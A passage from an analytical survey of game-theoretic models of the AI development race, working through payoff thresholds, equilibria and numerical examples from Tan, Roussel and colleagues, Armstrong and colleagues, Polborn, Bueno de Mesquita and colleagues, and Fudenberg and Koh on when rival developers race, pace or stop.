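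- deploying first: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- letting the rival deploy: −(1 − π)D

The expected damage, (1 − π)D, appears in both lines, so it cancels when Tan subtracts the second from the first, as c did for a country facing an accelerating rival in RAND's model. This leaves πV − I, so deploying first is better whenever V is above I/π, however large D is.

Suppose that deployment is 90% safe and costs 10, the damage is 200 and the prize is 30. A player who deploys first expects to lose 3 (27 − 20 − 10), but one who lets the rival deploy expects to lose 20. Each player therefore rushes to deploy, although both would be better off if nobody did. Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens the "suicide region". Here it runs from 11.1 to 33.3. If the damage is 2,000, the lower end stays at 11.1 and the upper end rises to 233.3, so a worse catastrophe widens the region.

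The damage cancels when the alternative to deploying now is the rival deploying now at the same risk. If the rival might also hold back, or would take more care, waiting lowers the chance of catastrophe, so the damage no longer cancels. The next table gives the smallest prize for which deploying is better than waiting, assuming throughout that deploying carries a 10% risk.

| Damage | Risk after waiting: 10% | Risk after waiting: 5% | Risk after waiting: 0% |
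|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 11.1 | 22.2 | 33.3 |
| 2,000 | 11.1 | 122.2 | 233.3 |

Only the 10% column describes Tan's case. The 5% column applies if there is an even chance that the rival will also hold back, or if the rival is certain to deploy but would halve the risk. Tan's result therefore no longer holds when a rival's restraint lowers the total risk.

Tan makes a similar point about nuclear weapons. In a nuclear standoff, a side that does not strike first can expect to survive, so the damage a war would cause still deters it from striking. Tan argues that AGI is different because waiting offers no protection, and distinguishes this from RAND's model, which describes a choice made before the race begins. Tan's game starts with the race already under way and assumes that the rival accelerates by default, which determines the outcome.

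Without this assumption, the suicide region is a coexistence band. At a prize of 30 and damage of 200, a player who is sure that the rival will never deploy gets 0 by waiting and −3 by deploying, so mutual waiting is stable too. A player should wait only if it is at least 85% sure that the rival will wait, but this threshold falls to 8.5% when the damage is 2,000. Tan compares payoffs at the moment of deployment and does not work out when players would deploy. Mutual waiting might still break down if each side expected the other to deploy as soon as it became profitable. Fudenberg and Koh study this timing problem directly.

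The damage can also give a player a reason to hurry. A player who thinks its own system would be safer than its rival's gains what Tan calls a "saviour premium" by deploying first, equal to the damage D times the difference between the two chances of safe deployment. If the player puts its own chance at 90% and the rival's at 88%, the premium is 4 when the damage is 200, and the smallest prize worth deploying for falls from 11.1 to 6.7. When the damage is 2,000, the premium is 40, four times the cost of deployment, and the player would deploy even if AGI had no value.

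As evidence, Tan cites the race between the United States and China, which sped up in 2024 and 2025 while experts were warning of existential risk. But decision-makers who did not believe the warnings would have behaved the same way.

### When one rival is ahead

Most of these models treat the rivals as equals. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, let one state lead and ask when each would pause the development of superintelligence. They use four variables:

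- The capability gap, Δ, is the leader's advantage, which is zero when the states are equal.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, when losing safely is as good as winning, to 1, when the winner takes all.
- The cost of losing control, C, is the harm done by an uncontrolled superintelligence, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1. When W is 1, C is the same as the damage-to-prize ratio r.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, determines how reliably the more capable side wins.

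Each state either pauses, which carries no risk, or races, which brings a 15% chance of catastrophe if that state wins. The 15% is a judgement based on surveys. Roussel and colleagues note that median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5%, but between 38% and 51% of more than 2,700 researchers saw at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as extinction or permanent loss of control.

If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). If only one state races, its odds of winning are multiplied by e^B, where B = 0.15/σ. When σ is 0.1, a state that races beats an equally capable state that pauses 82% of the time.

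Each state then has two thresholds. Let R be the chance that its rival wins when both make the same choice. The cooperation threshold is the cost at which a state pauses if its rival does:

C ≥ (W/0.15) × (1 − e^(−B)) × R − 1.

The unilateral-break threshold is the cost at which it pauses even if its rival races:

C ≥ (0.85W/0.15) × (e^B − 1) × R − 1.

A state that is likely to lose has a high R, so it needs a stronger fear of catastrophe before it will pause. Together the thresholds produce four "worlds". In Preemption both states race, and in Safe Harmony both pause. In Trust, both of those outcomes are stable. In Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races. With W at 1 and σ at 0.1, the formulas give these ranges of C:

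| Capability gap | Leader's chance if both choose alike | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | Below 1.59 | 1.59 to 8.86 | None | Above 8.86 |
| 0.1 | 73% | Below 2.79 | 2.79 to 4.31 | None | Above 4.31 |
| 0.2 | 88% | Below 1.35 | None | 1.35 to 3.56 | Above 3.56 |

Inequality narrows the coexistence band from both ends. The lower end rises because the laggard would probably lose a careful race, so only a greater danger keeps it from speeding up. The upper end falls because the leader has a good chance of winning even when cautious, so it stops racing at a lower level of danger. The band closes at a gap of about 0.134, where the leader would win 79% of the time on equal terms.

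Beyond that point, trust no longer decides the outcome. At a gap of 0.2, a leader that pauses still beats a racing laggard 62% of the time, and the chance of catastrophe is just under 6%, compared with 15% if both race. The leader may prefer this to racing, but the laggard's best chance is to race while the leader pauses. Assuring the laggard that the leader will pause therefore gives it a reason to race.

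In Roussel and colleagues' formulas, the range of costs in which racing is the only stable outcome first grows with the gap between the states, from costs below 1.59 at parity to costs below about 3.1 at a gap of 0.134, and then shrinks. A state that is slightly behind can therefore be harder to restrain than one that is level with its rival. This does not quite fit their claim that the temptation to cut corners is greatest when the states are neck and neck.

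When the states are equal, cutting the prize W from 1 to 0.7 lowers the band's two thresholds from 1.59 and 8.86 to 0.81 and 5.91. Keeping W at 1 and raising σ from 0.1 to 0.2 also lowers them, to 0.76 and 2.16. Roussel and colleagues interpret σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their equations one state always wins. A higher σ means that luck counts for more and speed for less. When one of two equal states races and the other pauses, the racer wins 68% of the time at a σ of 0.2, compared with 82% at 0.1.

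The 15% sets both the danger of racing and the speed gained by it. If it were 30%, the band for equal states would run from 0.58 to about 21. Mutual caution would be easier to sustain, but a state facing a racer would have to fear catastrophe far more before it paused alone.

The paper presents its cautious option as a moratorium, but in the equations one state still wins safely when both pause, so the option amounts to careful building, much like RAND's baseline pace. If a pause instead meant building nothing, and both states valued the status quo halfway between winning and losing, a lone racer would be certain to win the race. With W at 1, its expected payoff would be 0.85 − 0.15C, so either state would hold back against a pausing rival once C reached about 2.3, whatever the gap. A state facing a racer would be certain to lose unless it raced too. The reckless equilibrium would then have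 no upper limit, and Subversion would disappear.

### The models side by side

| Model | Cautious option | Assumption that decides the game | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* | Not starting self-improvement | Whether a second player adds risk | At a risk of 3/2, caution is dominant if so, stag hunt if not |
| Abraham and colleagues | Building carefully | One reckless country creates the full risk | Prisoner's dilemma at low risk, stag hunt at high risk |
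| *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* | Building nothing | A lone builder wins by default | Prisoner's dilemma below W/(W + D), stag hunt above |
| Katzke and Futerman | Building nothing | States want security, and racing alone endangers the racer | Stag hunt |
| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum | Not putting speed first | Winning brings limited gains and cooperation large ones | Stag hunt |
| Root | Cooperating instead of sabotaging | Shared risk enters only at the end | Prisoner's dilemma, then possible cooperation |
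| Tan | Waiting to deploy | The rival will deploy anyway, at the same risk | A rush to deploy, however great the damage |
| Roussel and colleagues | Pausing, then winning or losing safely | The size of the capability gap | Stag hunt possible near parity, lone caution by the leader at larger gaps |

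## Models with degrees of precaution

Developers can usually choose how much precaution to take. A company can test a new system for six months, three months or a week, and its competitor can respond by shortening its own testing a little. Several models therefore let precaution vary continuously. Some have a single equilibrium and others have a range of equilibria, depending on how strongly each rival's precaution responds to the other's.

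### How one rival's care affects another's

With two choices, precautions were strategic complements if the second reckless rival added less risk than the first. With a continuous choice, a rival's payoff is U(x, y), where x is its own care and y is the other's. The marginal return to care, ∂U/∂x, measures what the rival gains or loses by being slightly more careful. Care is a strategic complement if this return rises with the other's care (∂²U/∂x∂y > 0) and a strategic substitute if it falls.

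*Multimarket Oligopoly* (Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer, 1983) criticised earlier work for looking at how a competitor's aggression affects a firm's total profit, when the firm's response depends on its marginal profit. The same distinction applies to a risky race. A reckless rival makes everyone worse off, but it could make further precaution either more or less worthwhile for the others.

A graph of one rival's best reply against the other rival's level of care shows how complements can produce several equilibria. Two identical rivals are in equilibrium wherever the best-reply curve crosses the diagonal, which marks equal care. Complementarity makes the curve slope upward, but a gentle slope may cross the diagonal only once. An S-shaped curve can cross it three times. Such a curve is nearly flat when the other rival is careless, because one careful party achieves little. It then climbs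 steeply and flattens again when the other rival is very careful.

Suppose care runs from 0 to 100 and the curve crosses the diagonal at 10, 50 and 90. If both rivals are at exactly 50, neither gains by moving. But the curve is steeper than the diagonal there, so any small change grows. If one rival drops to 48, the other's best reply might be 45, the best reply to 45 might be 39, and the two move towards 10. A small rise above 50 sends them towards 90. Near 10 and 90 the curve is flatter than the diagonal, so each reply undoes part of the change. The middle crossing is therefore unstable, and it separates starting points that lead to caution from those that lead to recklessness.

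Milgrom and Roberts (1990), in *Rationalizability, Learning, and Equilibrium in Games with Strategic Complementarities*, proved that under many kinds of learning and adjustment, players eventually stay between the lowest and the highest equilibrium. The result holds for a class of games that includes arms races and competition in research. It predicts where players end up if there is only one equilibrium, but if there are several, it only narrows the outcome to somewhere between the most reckless and the most cautious.

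### An early model with one equilibrium

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues (2013; journal version 2016), each of n teams chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1, the probability that its AI works without disaster if it wins. Each team also has a capability, a random number between 0 and μ, and the team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI. When μ is high, capability matters more to winning than cutting corners on safety does. As before, e is the enmity between teams, and only the winner's safety level affects the risk of disaster.

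Take the case in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If all teams choose the same s, each wins with probability 1/n. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth es, so the cut brings in εes/μ. But the team might have won anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of disaster, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost are equal when

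s = μ/(en),

and if μ is at least en, all teams choose complete safety.

Only one common safety level satisfies this condition. As all the teams become less careful, a team gains less from a further cut in safety, because winning is worth less when the winner's AI will probably fail, while the loss from the cut stays at ε/n. The race to the bottom therefore stops before safety reaches zero.

For two teams with μ and e both equal to 1, the equilibrium is s = 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. A team's best reply is 0.33 to a rival with no safety and 0.82 to a perfectly safe rival. Safety is a strategic complement here, but a team's best reply rises by less than its rival's safety does, so the best-reply curve crosses the diagonal only once and there is no equilibrium in which the teams choose different safety levels.

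The same example becomes a stag hunt if the teams may choose only between safety levels of 1 and 0.5:

| | Other chooses 1 | Other chooses 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Own safety 1 | 0.50 | 0.125 |
| Own safety 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.25 |

If teams can choose only full or half safety, mutual full safety is stable, because halving its safety would leave a team worse off. With the full range available, a team facing a perfectly safe rival can choose 0.82 and get 0.54, more than the 0.50 it would get by staying perfectly safe. Its rival then reduces its own safety, and the two keep cutting until both reach 0.5. A two-choice model can therefore have a cautious equilibrium that disappears when teams can reduce safety in small steps. The outcome depends on how finely developers can adjust their precautions as well as on how dangerous the technology is.

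What the teams know also affects the risk. In the two-team example, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if each team learns its own capability, and stays at 67% if the teams also learn each other's. A team that knows it is weak can win only by taking risks, and a leader that sees a close second has to cut its safety to stay ahead. Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard, a case where people would be better off not knowing something.

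### A whole range of equilibria

In Polborn's model, every competitor ends up with some version of the technology, and the least restricted version sets the risk for everybody. This is weakest-link risk with a continuous choice. Each of N rivals chooses how loose to leave its restrictions, x, up to a maximum. If the loosest level anyone chooses is x_max, a catastrophe happens with probability F(x_max). Otherwise the rivals compete, and rival i wins with probability

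x_i^α / (x_1^α + … + x_N^α).

The number α measures how decisive an advantage is. If one of two rivals is 10% looser than the other, it wins 57% of the time when α is 3 and 95% of the time when α is 30. A catastrophe costs every rival 1, the winner gets π, and a surviving loser gets 0, so π is the prize divided by the damage, or 1/r. Rival i's payoff is its chance of winning times π_i times the chance of survival, minus the chance of catastrophe:

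U_i = [1 − F(x_max)] · [x_i^α / (x_1^α + … + x_N^α)] · π_i − F(x_max).

A rival that is stricter than the loosest competitor can relax its restrictions slightly and improve its chance of winning without adding any risk. In any equilibrium without randomising, all rivals therefore choose the same level of precaution, even if they value victory very differently. Minimal precaution by all rivals is always an equilibrium, like mutual acceleration in RAND's model, because a rival that tightens its restrictions alone makes nobody safer.

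For a safer common level to be an equilibrium, no rival may gain by becoming slightly looser than the rest. If a rival loosens by 1%, its chance of winning rises by about α(N − 1)/N² percentage points, and each point is worth π/100. The loosening also makes survival less likely. Polborn measures this with the survival elasticity, the percentage by which the chance of survival falls when restrictions become 1% looser. If a 1% loosening lowers the chance of survival from 0.6 to 0.588, the elasticity is 2. A rival that does not survive loses 1 plus the π/N it could have expected from the contest. The gain does not exceed the loss if

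(N − 1)/N² × απ/(1 + π/N) ≤ survival elasticity.

With two rivals, the left side is α/(4r + 2), where r is the ratio of damage to prize. It is α/6 when the damage equals the prize (π = 1) and α/42 when the damage is ten times the prize (π = 0.1), so a larger ratio makes restraint easier to sustain.

Polborn's example assumes that risk rises in proportion to looseness. The survival elasticity is then p/(1 − p), where p is the chance of catastrophe, and the condition gives the lowest risk that two rivals can sustain:

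| Damage-to-prize ratio | α = 3 | α = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 83% |
| 10 | 7% | 42% |

How quickly the risk rises with looseness does not affect these figures. If it rose twice as fast, the rivals would be half as loose and would run the same risk. They gain nothing from even the 7% risk, because when all are equally loose, each has the same chance of winning as if all were perfectly safe.

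Maximal recklessness is the only equilibrium if its risk is below the figure in the table. If its risk is 50% and α is 30, rivals can sustain restraint only if the damage is at least 7 times the prize. Above that ratio, restraint and maximal recklessness are both stable however large the damage becomes, as in the two-choice model with fixed risk. A large enough α makes maximal recklessness the only equilibrium, however small the prize is compared with the damage.

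With two rivals and proportional risk, every common level between the safest equilibrium and the maximum is also an equilibrium, because the best-reply curve runs along the diagonal over this whole range. If one rival accidentally moves to another level in the range, the other's best reply is to match it, and neither then has a reason to go back. The pair can therefore drift towards either safety or danger.

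### The most reckless rival, and who goes first

When rivals value winning differently, the one with the highest π has the most to gain by edging ahead, so its preferences alone determine which common levels are stable. With α = 3 again, two rivals with a ratio of 10 could hold the risk to 7%, but if one of them instead has a ratio of 1, the lowest stable risk is 33%. The more cautious rival accepts this higher risk because its own restraint would lower its chance of winning without preventing anything. Polborn suggests the same logic could explain why criminal gangs escalate their violence although they all fear a government crackdown.

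The model has many equilibria because the rivals all choose at the same time. Polborn notes that if they choose in sequence, only the best equilibrium remains. With two equal rivals, the second will match any level of precaution in the stable range, so the first knows that it would gain no advantage by being less careful. It therefore picks the safest level that the second will match.

When rivals are unequal, it matters who chooses first. If the rival with a ratio of 1 must choose first and cannot change its choice, it will choose the 7% level, since the more cautious rival will match it there and anything looser would only add risk. If the cautious rival goes first, the other can overtake it. A binding first move is therefore most useful from the rival most tempted by the prize. In Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*,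 people playing in sequence free-rode least when the weakest link determined the outcome, but they were not competing for a prize.

The absence of a prize also explains why Hirshleifer's original analysis was much more hopeful. He compared weakest-link goods with ordinary public goods, where contributions add up and people leave the work to others. With a weakest-link good, the smallest contribution sets the total, so shirking is much less attractive because nobody else can make up the difference. Hirshleifer thought this explained why people behave unselfishly in disasters, when a community's survival may depend on each person doing their duty. According to Polborn, he also argued that people would naturally settle on the best equilibrium.

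In Polborn's model, restraint protects everyone, as in Hirshleifer's, but it also helps a competitor win. Complete safety would be an equilibrium if there were no prize. Any prize above zero rules it out, because when precautions are nearly complete, relaxing them slightly adds almost no risk but improves the chance of winning. The rivals may still settle on the best equilibrium, as Hirshleifer expected, but that equilibrium can be very dangerous.

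Other work on public goods suggests that the multiplicity depends on the smallest contribution alone determining the outcome. Cornes (2007), in *Weak Links, Good Shots*, studied "weaker-link" goods, for which the smallest contribution matters most but the others also count, and found a single equilibrium. Barbieri and Malueg's *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information* still finds several equilibria when each participant knows only their own cost of contributing, and even the best of these is inefficient. Neither model includes a race, but Cornes's result is a reason to be cautious about Polborn's continuous range of equilibria, since in a real race the second most reckless developer probably adds at least some danger.

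### Speed and safety from the same budget

In Polborn's model, the only drawback of restrictions is a loss of competitive strength. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed makes a firm more likely to reach AGI first, while safety lowers the risk of "doom" but delays arrival. The authors assume that the industry's total resources are fixed, and find that dividing them among more firms shifts more of them into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

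In their model, a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI only while the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, the risk is so high that AGI has negative expected value even for the firm that builds it, but the firms race anyway. Dziuda explains in an account of the paper from UChicago Harris (2026), where she and Bueno de Mesquita work, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had stayed in the market, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

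For example, suppose AGI is worth 100 to the winner, every firm loses 1,000 if doom occurs, and the winner has a 12% chance of causing doom.

- A firm that wins can expect 0.88 × 100 − 0.12 × 1,000 = −32.
- A firm that lets a rival win can expect −0.12 × 1,000 = −120.

This is the same trap as Tan's "suicide region". The damage is ten times the prize, so the expected value of winning turns negative once the risk passes 1/11, or about 9%. If having more firms in the race pushes the risk past that point, the firms would prefer that nobody had started it.

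One firm's caution can also slow the others, apparently because it makes losing the race less harmful to them. Suppose, using the same figures, that a rival credibly commits to a slower and safer approach that cuts its risk of causing doom from 12% to 4%. A firm's expected loss if that rival wins falls from 120 to 40. The advantage of winning over losing therefore falls from 88 to 8, and the firm has much less reason to spend its budget on speed. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that competitors slow down in response to a credible commitment, and that all the firms can end up better off. The commitment has to be credible because a firm that could quietly speed up again would be tempted to, and rivals who expected this would not slow down.

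More resources always bring AGI sooner. Below the critical number of firms, they can also make it safer, because each firm has room to put resources into safety as well as capability. Above that number, they make it more dangerous. Limiting computing power could therefore reduce the danger when there are many firms but increase it when there are few.

### Why the models disagree about the number of rivals

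Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that more firms make the race riskier, and Armstrong and colleagues mostly agree. In the earlier example with μ and e equal to 1, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 80%. Polborn finds the opposite when no rival values the prize more than it fears the damage. In that case, the best equilibrium is most dangerous with two competitors and becomes safer as more join.

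The models differ in how often a rival suffers from its own carelessness. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a team's safety matters only if the team wins. With five teams, each wins a fifth of the time, so the expected harm to a team from cutting safety is smaller than with two, while the gain from a small cut is the same. In Polborn's model, a rival that becomes the least cautious raises the risk for itself and everyone else whether or not it wins. Adding competitors does not reduce that harm, and it makes a small advantage less likely to decide the contest. Rivals in his model also lose no strength when others enter, whereas in the later paper more firms share the same pool of resources.

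Polborn's formula exaggerates the improvement, however. It only checks whether a rival would gain by loosening its restrictions slightly, which is enough for two rivals in his example but not for larger groups. Take ten rivals with a damage-to-prize ratio of 10 and α = 30. The formula gives a lowest stable risk of 21%. But a rival that becomes 10% looser than the other nine raises its chance of winning from 10% to 66% and adds only 2 percentage points of risk, so it would do it. Polborn's full equilibrium condition covers steps of any size, and applying it gives higher figures:

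| Number of rivals | Lowest risk, checking small steps only | Lowest risk, checking steps of any size |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42% | 42% |
| 5 | 32% | 38% |
| 10 | 21% | 34% |

Two rivals are still the worst case, but by a much smaller margin. For AI, the effect of the number of rivals depends mainly on whether a careless developer that falls behind is still dangerous. If it is, each developer faces the full consequences of becoming the most reckless, as in Polborn's model. If only the first system to arrive matters, each developer's own care makes less difference as the number of developers grows.

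The model of Armstrong and colleagues also has an exception. Adding teams makes the race safer if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than corner-cutting. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more teams.

Rivals in these models choose their level of care once, without seeing what the others do, except in Polborn's version with sequential moves. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) point out in *Racing to Ruin* that the model of Armstrong and colleagues therefore cannot address observation or timing. When firms can watch each other, one may be willing to stop first if it expects its rival to notice and stop too.

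## Races that unfold over time

When a firm visibly slows down, its rival may slow down too or use the chance to catch up. Fudenberg and Koh model this interaction in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, published in September 2026 after the heads of several AI companies called for "pacing the frontier". They ask when two firms that care only about profit would slow to a safe pace without a government forcing them to.

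Each firm chooses a speed between 0 and 1 at every moment, and its capability is the sum of its past speeds. A safety line, which represents the state of safety research and institutions, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. The race poses no danger while the more advanced firm is on or below the line. Once that firm is above the line, disaster can strike at any moment, and the hazard (the rate at which disasters arrive) stays level or rises as the firm moves further ahead of safety. During a pause, the danger continues until the safety line catches up with the leading firm. A firm that is behind adds no danger of its own, as with weakest-link risk.

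A firm advancing at full speed raises its own profit at rate α and lowers its rival's at rate β. (This α is unrelated to Polborn's.) Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when both advance. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, and the firms ignore any other harm it causes.

The damage is therefore lost future profit, which rises and falls with the prize. The outcome depends on the hazard relative to the return on capability, which corresponds to the damage-to-prize ratio r. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also considered the losses to society.

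### Racing, pacing and the two cutoffs

Fudenberg and Koh compare two strategies. A firm that follows the racing strategy always goes at full speed. Under the pacing strategy, its speed depends on where the firms stand:

- Tied firms below the safety line race up to it and then advance along it at speed g. If they are somewhat above the line, they pause until safety catches up. If they are far above it, they race, because waiting would take too long.
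- A firm that is behind races until it catches up.
- A firm that is ahead makes its most profitable reply to a rival that is catching up. It may slow down at once, race a little further before pausing, or never stop.

A race can become more dangerous as it goes on, so the effective hazard h summarizes its danger in a single number. It is the constant hazard that would make a race from the safety line worth exactly as much as the real one.

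Suppose the firms are tied on the safety line. Their profits grow at α − β if both race and at g(α − β) if both pace. Mutual racing therefore adds (1 − g)(α − β) to growth and h to the danger, so both firms prefer mutual pacing if h exceeds the added growth. If h is smaller, mutual pacing cannot last, because a firm that races earns at least the mutual-racing payoff whatever its rival does, and that payoff is higher than the one from mutual pacing.

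Suppose one firm is ahead and its rival always races. If the leader paces, it gives up (1 − g)α of growth and the rival does not slow down in return. Racing is therefore the leader's best reply as long as h is no larger than (1 − g)α.

| Effective hazard h | Which strategies are equilibria |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only |
| From (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α | Both racing and pacing |
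| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing only |

The middle row is the coexistence band, and its width is (1 − g)β. A firm loses less by slowing down if its rival slows down too, and β measures how much less. The band would vanish if a rival's progress did no harm.

Unlike RAND's one-shot model, Fudenberg and Koh's has an upper cutoff. In both models, a firm tied with a rival that was certain to race would do best to race at any hazard. Above the upper cutoff, however, neither firm should be certain that the other will race. A firm that found itself ahead would gain by slowing down for a while, so it would abandon a plan to always race. Fudenberg and Koh exclude that plan because they count only plans that a firm would carry out in every position, including positions that never arise.

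### Why slowing down alone fails

In the main example, α is 2, β is 1 and g is 1/2, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The discount rate ρ is 3. The hazard rises in proportion to the frontier's lead over safety, steeply enough that h is 0.9. This lies between the cutoffs, so pacing and racing are both equilibria. For each unit of current profit, tied firms on the safety line can expect a total of 0.4 if they pace and 0.3448 if they race.

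Suppose one firm is on the safety line with a capability of 0.20 and its rival is at 0.10. If the leader slows to the speed of safety, the rival catches up after 0.2 units of time. The leader's payoff depends on what happens next. Fudenberg and Koh report the first two figures below, and the third follows from their formulas.

| Leader's choice | Rival's choice after catching up | Leader's payoff |
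|---|---|---|
| Race immediately | Never catches up | 0.3448 |
| Slow down, then race | Races | 0.3396 |
| Slow down, then pace | Paces | 0.3699 |

A leader that slows down gets a short period without danger but loses its lead. That trade is not worth making if the rival always races, but it is clearly better than racing on if the rival will pace once it has caught up. On these figures, the leader should slow down if it thinks there is at least a 17% chance that the rival will pace.

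Whether tied firms wait for safety also depends on where they start. In this example, they wait only if they are less than about 0.65 above the line, a distance they would cover by racing for 1.3 units of time. Beyond that, they race forever even under the pacing strategy. The cautious outcome may therefore no longer be available to rivals who start trying to coordinate too late.

### What favours pacing

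Fudenberg and Koh prove that faster safety progress, a higher hazard and greater patience all favour pacing. The effect of safety progress is easiest to see when the hazard is the same everywhere above the line. With α at 2 and β at 1, the cutoffs are:

| Speed of safety progress g | Racing only | Both | Pacing only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Below 0.75 | 0.75 to 1.5 | Above 1.5 |
| 0.5 | Below 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 | Above 1 |
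| 0.75 | Below 0.25 | 0.25 to 0.5 | Above 0.5 |

At a hazard of 0.6, racing is the only equilibrium in the first row, racing and pacing are both equilibria in the second, and pacing is the only one in the third. When safety advances quickly, firms that keep pace with it give up little growth.

If the hazard rises with the lead over safety, faster safety progress also makes racing less dangerous, because the firms don't get as far ahead. The net effect still favours pacing but may not be enough to remove the racing equilibrium. With the example's profit and discount rates, racing remains an equilibrium at any g below 1 if each unit of lead adds 4 or less to the hazard. Patience matters only when the hazard rises during a race, because patient firms give more weight to the later, more dangerous stages.

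These results depend on safety advancing at the same speed whatever the firms do. If researchers need the newest systems to make progress on safety, a pause would lower g and make pacing harder to sustain. At a hazard of 0.6, a fall in g from 0.75 to 0.25 would take the firms from the third row to the first. If firms instead moved staff and computers into safety research when they slowed down, g would rise.

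In the model, both firms also know the hazard and can see where the safety line is. Real developers disagree about both. A firm that puts the hazard below the lower cutoff expects to do better by racing, even if its rival puts it far higher and is willing to pace. The model also has only two firms. Because the most advanced firm determines the danger, a third firm that kept racing could undo the restraint of the other two.

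### Threats and late detection

Firms can also make their behaviour depend on the past. Under a "grim trigger", they respond to any departure from pacing by switching to the reckless equilibrium and racing forever, much like the retaliation in Skyrms's repeated game. Fudenberg and Koh show that this threat sustains permanent pacing exactly when both firms prefer mutual pacing to mutual racing, which gives the lower cutoff again. The result covers many kinds of profit function, but the hazard must never exceed (1 − g)α, because otherwise a firm might not want to carry out its threat to race.

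The most profitable outcome for the firms is not always the safest. If racing raises a firm's profit fast enough to outweigh both discounting and the danger, there is an equilibrium in which the firms take turns to race, and both earn more than they would by pacing. Fudenberg and Koh also prove that racing forever is the only outcome from a tie on the safety line if the hazard is below the lower cutoff and firms discount the future heavily enough. With α at 2 and β at 1, the discount rate would have to be above 4.5, so this result does not apply to their own example.

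A threat to retaliate deters a firm from breaking away only if its rival would find out in time. AI companies often have internal models that are more advanced than their public ones, so Fudenberg and Koh add a lag L between developing a capability and deploying it. The capability becomes visible to rivals, earns profit and creates risk only once it is deployed. A firm that breaks away can therefore build a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival responds, and it keeps that lead even if the rival then races. Between the two cutoffs, pacing survives only if the lag is no longer than a limit, L*.

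To put the limit in months, suppose that the hazard is constant above the line and that a firm racing against a paused rival would double its profit every year. Keeping the example's other values, Fudenberg and Koh's formula gives:

| Hazard | Chance of disaster per year above the safety line | Longest lag at which pacing survives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16% | None |
| 0.6 | 19% | 3 months |
| 0.7 | 22% | 7 months |
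| 0.8 | 24% | 12 months |
| 0.9 | 27% | 21 months |
| 1 or more | 29% or more | No limit |

The risks in the table are very high because the firms count only their own lost profits. The firms are also impatient, valuing a profit one year away at 35% of the same profit today. Halving the discount rate raises the limit at a hazard of 0.9 from 21 months to 49. The figures are illustrative, but they show that early detection matters a lot near the lower cutoff. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the lag.

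Mutual racing is also an equilibrium at every lag in this version, even when the hazard is high. The test is weaker than before, because it requires only that no firm would gain by departing from the expected course of play.

### When stopping is permanent

Fudenberg and Koh studied a starker choice two months earlier in *Racing to Ruin*. In their model, a firm that stops developing can never restart. Only development is dangerous, so a firm that has stopped can keep selling what it has built at no further risk.

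If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes past the first point at which a firm would want to stop if its rival had stopped at the same level. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will notice and, with nobody left to race, will stop too. Tan's model left open whether mutual waiting would unravel. In *Racing to Ruin* it does not, provided that each firm can see what the other does and knows that the other is rational.

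If firms take too long to detect that a rival has stopped, the limit may fail. The first firm to stop then falls behind while the danger continues, and racing until disaster becomes an equilibrium. If detection is fast enough, every equilibrium ends in a stop, although each firm would prefer to stop second. The firms then overshoot the limit by an amount that shrinks as detection gets faster.

Faster detection can also do harm when firms doubt each other. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a rival may be of a type that never stops. In one of their examples, a firm that sees only a 10% chance that its rival is rational faces these possibilities, according to their formulas:

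| Average time for news of a stop to arrive | Result |
|---|---|
| 2 | Stopping at once and racing to ruin are both equilibria |
| 1.25 | Every equilibrium is a race to ruin |
| Less than 0.83 | Racing forever is no longer an equilibrium |

In the first row, rational firms can agree to stop at the same moment. When news travels somewhat faster, each firm is tempted to keep going until it has proof that the other has stopped, so the agreement collapses. When news travels faster still, stopping first becomes worthwhile because a rational rival will soon follow.

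### Returns along the way

In the repeated version of RAND's model, Abraham and colleagues let the countries choose a pace over many rounds. If AGI does not arrive in a given round, which happens with probability p, the countries collect an interim return from ordinary AI progress and play again. When AGI arrives, they receive the payoffs of the one-shot game.

| | Other country: baseline | Other country: accelerated |
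|---|---|---|
| Own choice: baseline | C | E |
| Own choice: accelerated | F | D |

Suppose first that each country commits to one pace until AGI arrives. Mutual caution is then an equilibrium if

((1 − p)/p) × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < C − F.

In the earlier example, with A at 110, B at 10 and x at 0.2, accelerating alone gained 30, so caution was stable once the shared cost c exceeded 30. If p is 0.9, the race goes nine rounds without AGI on average. A country that earns 3 more per round by accelerating alone than under mutual caution (F = C + 3) then gains another 27 on average, and caution is stable only if c exceeds 57. If it earns 3 less per round, c need only exceed 3. Small differences in ordinary revenue can matter as much as the prize for finishing first.

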